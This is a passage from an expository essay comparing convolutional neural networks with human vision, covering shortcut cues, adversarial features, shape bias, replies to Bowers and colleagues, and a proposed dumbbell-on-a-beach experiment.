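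But the researchers had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues used a BagNet's own answers to choose the crops, the probability it assigned to the correct label fell by 99 points. So the sharp drop was not unique to people. Its size is harder to interpret. Networks often give probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when the evidence is less clear, and this would turn a small loss of information into a large drop.

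Another comparison tested the ability to tell whether two shapes in a picture are the same or different. Firestone gave it as his example of a gap that fair testing had failed to close. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine CNNs on simple drawings and found that they performed at or near chance on this task. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

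Five months after Firestone's article appeared, Funke and colleagues reported that a ResNet-50 reached high accuracy on all 23 problems in the test, including those about sameness. It had already been trained on ImageNet and needed 28,000 training pictures for the test. The earlier networks had at most six layers, so their failure was weak evidence about larger CNNs. When trained on only 1,000 pictures, ResNet-50 still did worse on sameness than on spatial relations. Funke and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't show that the network differs from people, because people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the task.

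High accuracy can also mislead, as their third example shows. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline among distracting lines. The network scored 99.95% on new drawings of the same kind, while people scored 88%. When the lines were white instead of black, people scored 91%, but the network fell almost to chance. A BagNet, which can't follow a long outline, scored nearly 90% on the original task by detecting short lines with a loose end. The ResNet-50 seems to have used some other cue, because it still worked with distracting lines that made the BagNet fail.

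The closed-outline result is a reason to be cautious about the sameness result. A network could reach high accuracy on all 23 problems and still fail when the lines become thicker. Funke and colleagues note that their result may not hold for other reasoning tasks.

### Cues that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues questioned whether some of these errors are mistakes at all in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Suppose there are two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and f(x) is a number that a network computes from a picture x. The feature is useful if, on average over the data,

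E[y f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst possible change δ within a small limit:

E[min_δ y f(x + δ)] > 0

In a made-up example, y f(x) averages 0.2, and a change too small to see can lower it by 0.5. The worst such change brings the average down to −0.3, so the feature is useful on ordinary pictures but tends to indicate the wrong label on altered ones.

To find out whether networks learn such features, the researchers altered each training photograph slightly until a network gave it a chosen label, then recorded that label as correct. To a person, the photographs looked badly mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. But a new network trained on them classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

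This weakens the claim that a network fooled by tiny changes has learned nothing real about cats. The network is still unreliable, because a label that flips after an invisible change fails the first test in the table. A pattern can also be useful in one collection of images but useless in others, like the metal token in the hospital X-rays.

People have the opposite weakness. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and CNNs to classify unfamiliar objects. People focused on shape and overlooked many other features, even when those predicted the category better. They also tended to learn only one of several predictive features. Hermann found that CNNs, too, could rely on one feature when two predicted the label perfectly. Using only one of the available cues is therefore not a sign that a system lacks human-like understanding.

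### Replies to Bowers and newer evidence

Other researchers published replies alongside the article by Bowers and colleagues. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue that networks can express many different hypotheses about vision. If so, the failure of one network refutes only the hypothesis it expresses. Schrimpf, who led the development of Brain-Score, and his co-authors complained that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model and avoided public benchmarks.

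Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, accept that networks often fail to reproduce known features of human vision. They recommend keeping deep learning but choosing tasks closer to the ones vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled action. This partly overlaps with Lake and colleagues' proposal, since a person who wants to lift an object needs to know what it is resting on.

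In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and his co-authors deny that they want to abandon networks. They object to rewarding good predictions while playing down failures, and want models that explain experimental results. This is compatible with Firestone's position, since both call for experiments that isolate the cause of an error.

The more substantial disagreement is about whether larger networks will solve the problem. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that the mismatch between human and machine strategies worsens as networks grow. Lonnqvist and colleagues found that models began to approach human accuracy on fragmented objects only when trained on about 5 billion images. Both findings can be right, because a network may acquire a human ability while relying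 on different parts of the image than people do.

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that CNNs without feedback will remain biased towards texture whatever their training data, and that only new architectures can fix this. ResNet-50's low visual anagram score is consistent with this view, and training on stylised pictures barely improved such scores. But the childhood-vision diet roughly quadrupled the share of hidden shapes that a ResNet-50 could name, so training makes a large difference, though it has not yet closed the gap.

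A higher shape bias would not settle this argument. *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* (2024) reports a shape bias of 46.6% for an AlexNet with random weights, although its answers matched the correct shape only 5.75% of the time. The paper's proposed correction is the square root of the product of the two numbers, √(0.466 × 0.0575), or about 0.16. Across more than 100 trained models, increases in shape bias came at least as much from weaker responses to texture as from better use of shape.

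*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, found that people are much more biased towards shape than networks are. It suggests that networks may lack a human ability to use shape, or may extract shape well but give it too little weight. To investigate, the researchers fine-tuned a ViT on objects with substituted textures, then tested it on outlines alone. A network that had learned shape in general should cope without surface cues. But success would not show whether the network had this ability before fine-tuning.

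### A bare dumbbell on a beach

The 2015 example of dumbbells with arms can serve as the basis for a test of all four abilities. Suppose a classifier recognises dumbbells that people are holding in a gym. Researchers could then photograph the same dumbbells in three other situations, keeping their size, angle and sharpness similar. Taking real photographs avoids the traces left by pasting dumbbells into existing images.

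| Bare, gym floor | Held, on a beach | Bare, on a beach | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The classifier needs neither the arm nor the gym |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | It needs the arm |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | It needs the gym, or the beach misleads it |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Either the arm or the gym is enough, but the object alone is not |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | It needs the arm and the gym together |

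ImageNet also has a label for the seashore, and a classifier that gives this label has described the picture correctly. A fair test would therefore compare the score for "dumbbell" only with the scores for objects that are not in the picture. It should also show people the photographs briefly and have them choose from the same labels, because some of the dumbbells may be hard for anyone to recognise.

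If the classifier is right in all three situations, it has passed only the first test in the opening table. The researchers should then replace the dumbbell with an iron pipe, or lay its weights beside the bar. A classifier that labels the pipe a dumbbell is responding to something too general, such as dark metal. If it gives the separate parts that label, it may not detect how they fit together, although people might also call them a dumbbell.

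If the classifier fails on the beach, the researchers can freeze its features and train a new last layer on bare and held objects in many places other than beaches. If it then succeeds on the beach photographs, that would suggest that the features already contained the information but the old layer gave it too little weight. If it still fails after training on plenty of varied examples, that would suggest that earlier layers had lost the information or mixed it with the background. Such a failure would be evidence that this classifier lacks the competence, but not that every network does.

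A VLM can also answer questions about relations. It could be asked whether a strong wind would move the corner of a beach towel, first for a photograph in which the dumbbell lies on that corner and then for one in which it lies beside the towel. Both photographs contain the same objects, so a model that relies on the list of objects or on the wording of the question will give the same answer to both. A model that answers correctly across many such pairs must use the arrangement of the objects, and it probably also has some of the physical knowledge that Lake and colleagues consider necessary.

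A picture of a dumbbell on a beach tests how a model handles new combinations only if the training data has no dumbbells on beaches. Researchers can check this for ImageNet by looking through its dumbbell photographs. If a VLM was trained on billions of pictures from the web, they probably include people exercising on beaches, so a dumbbell in a bird's nest might be a better test.
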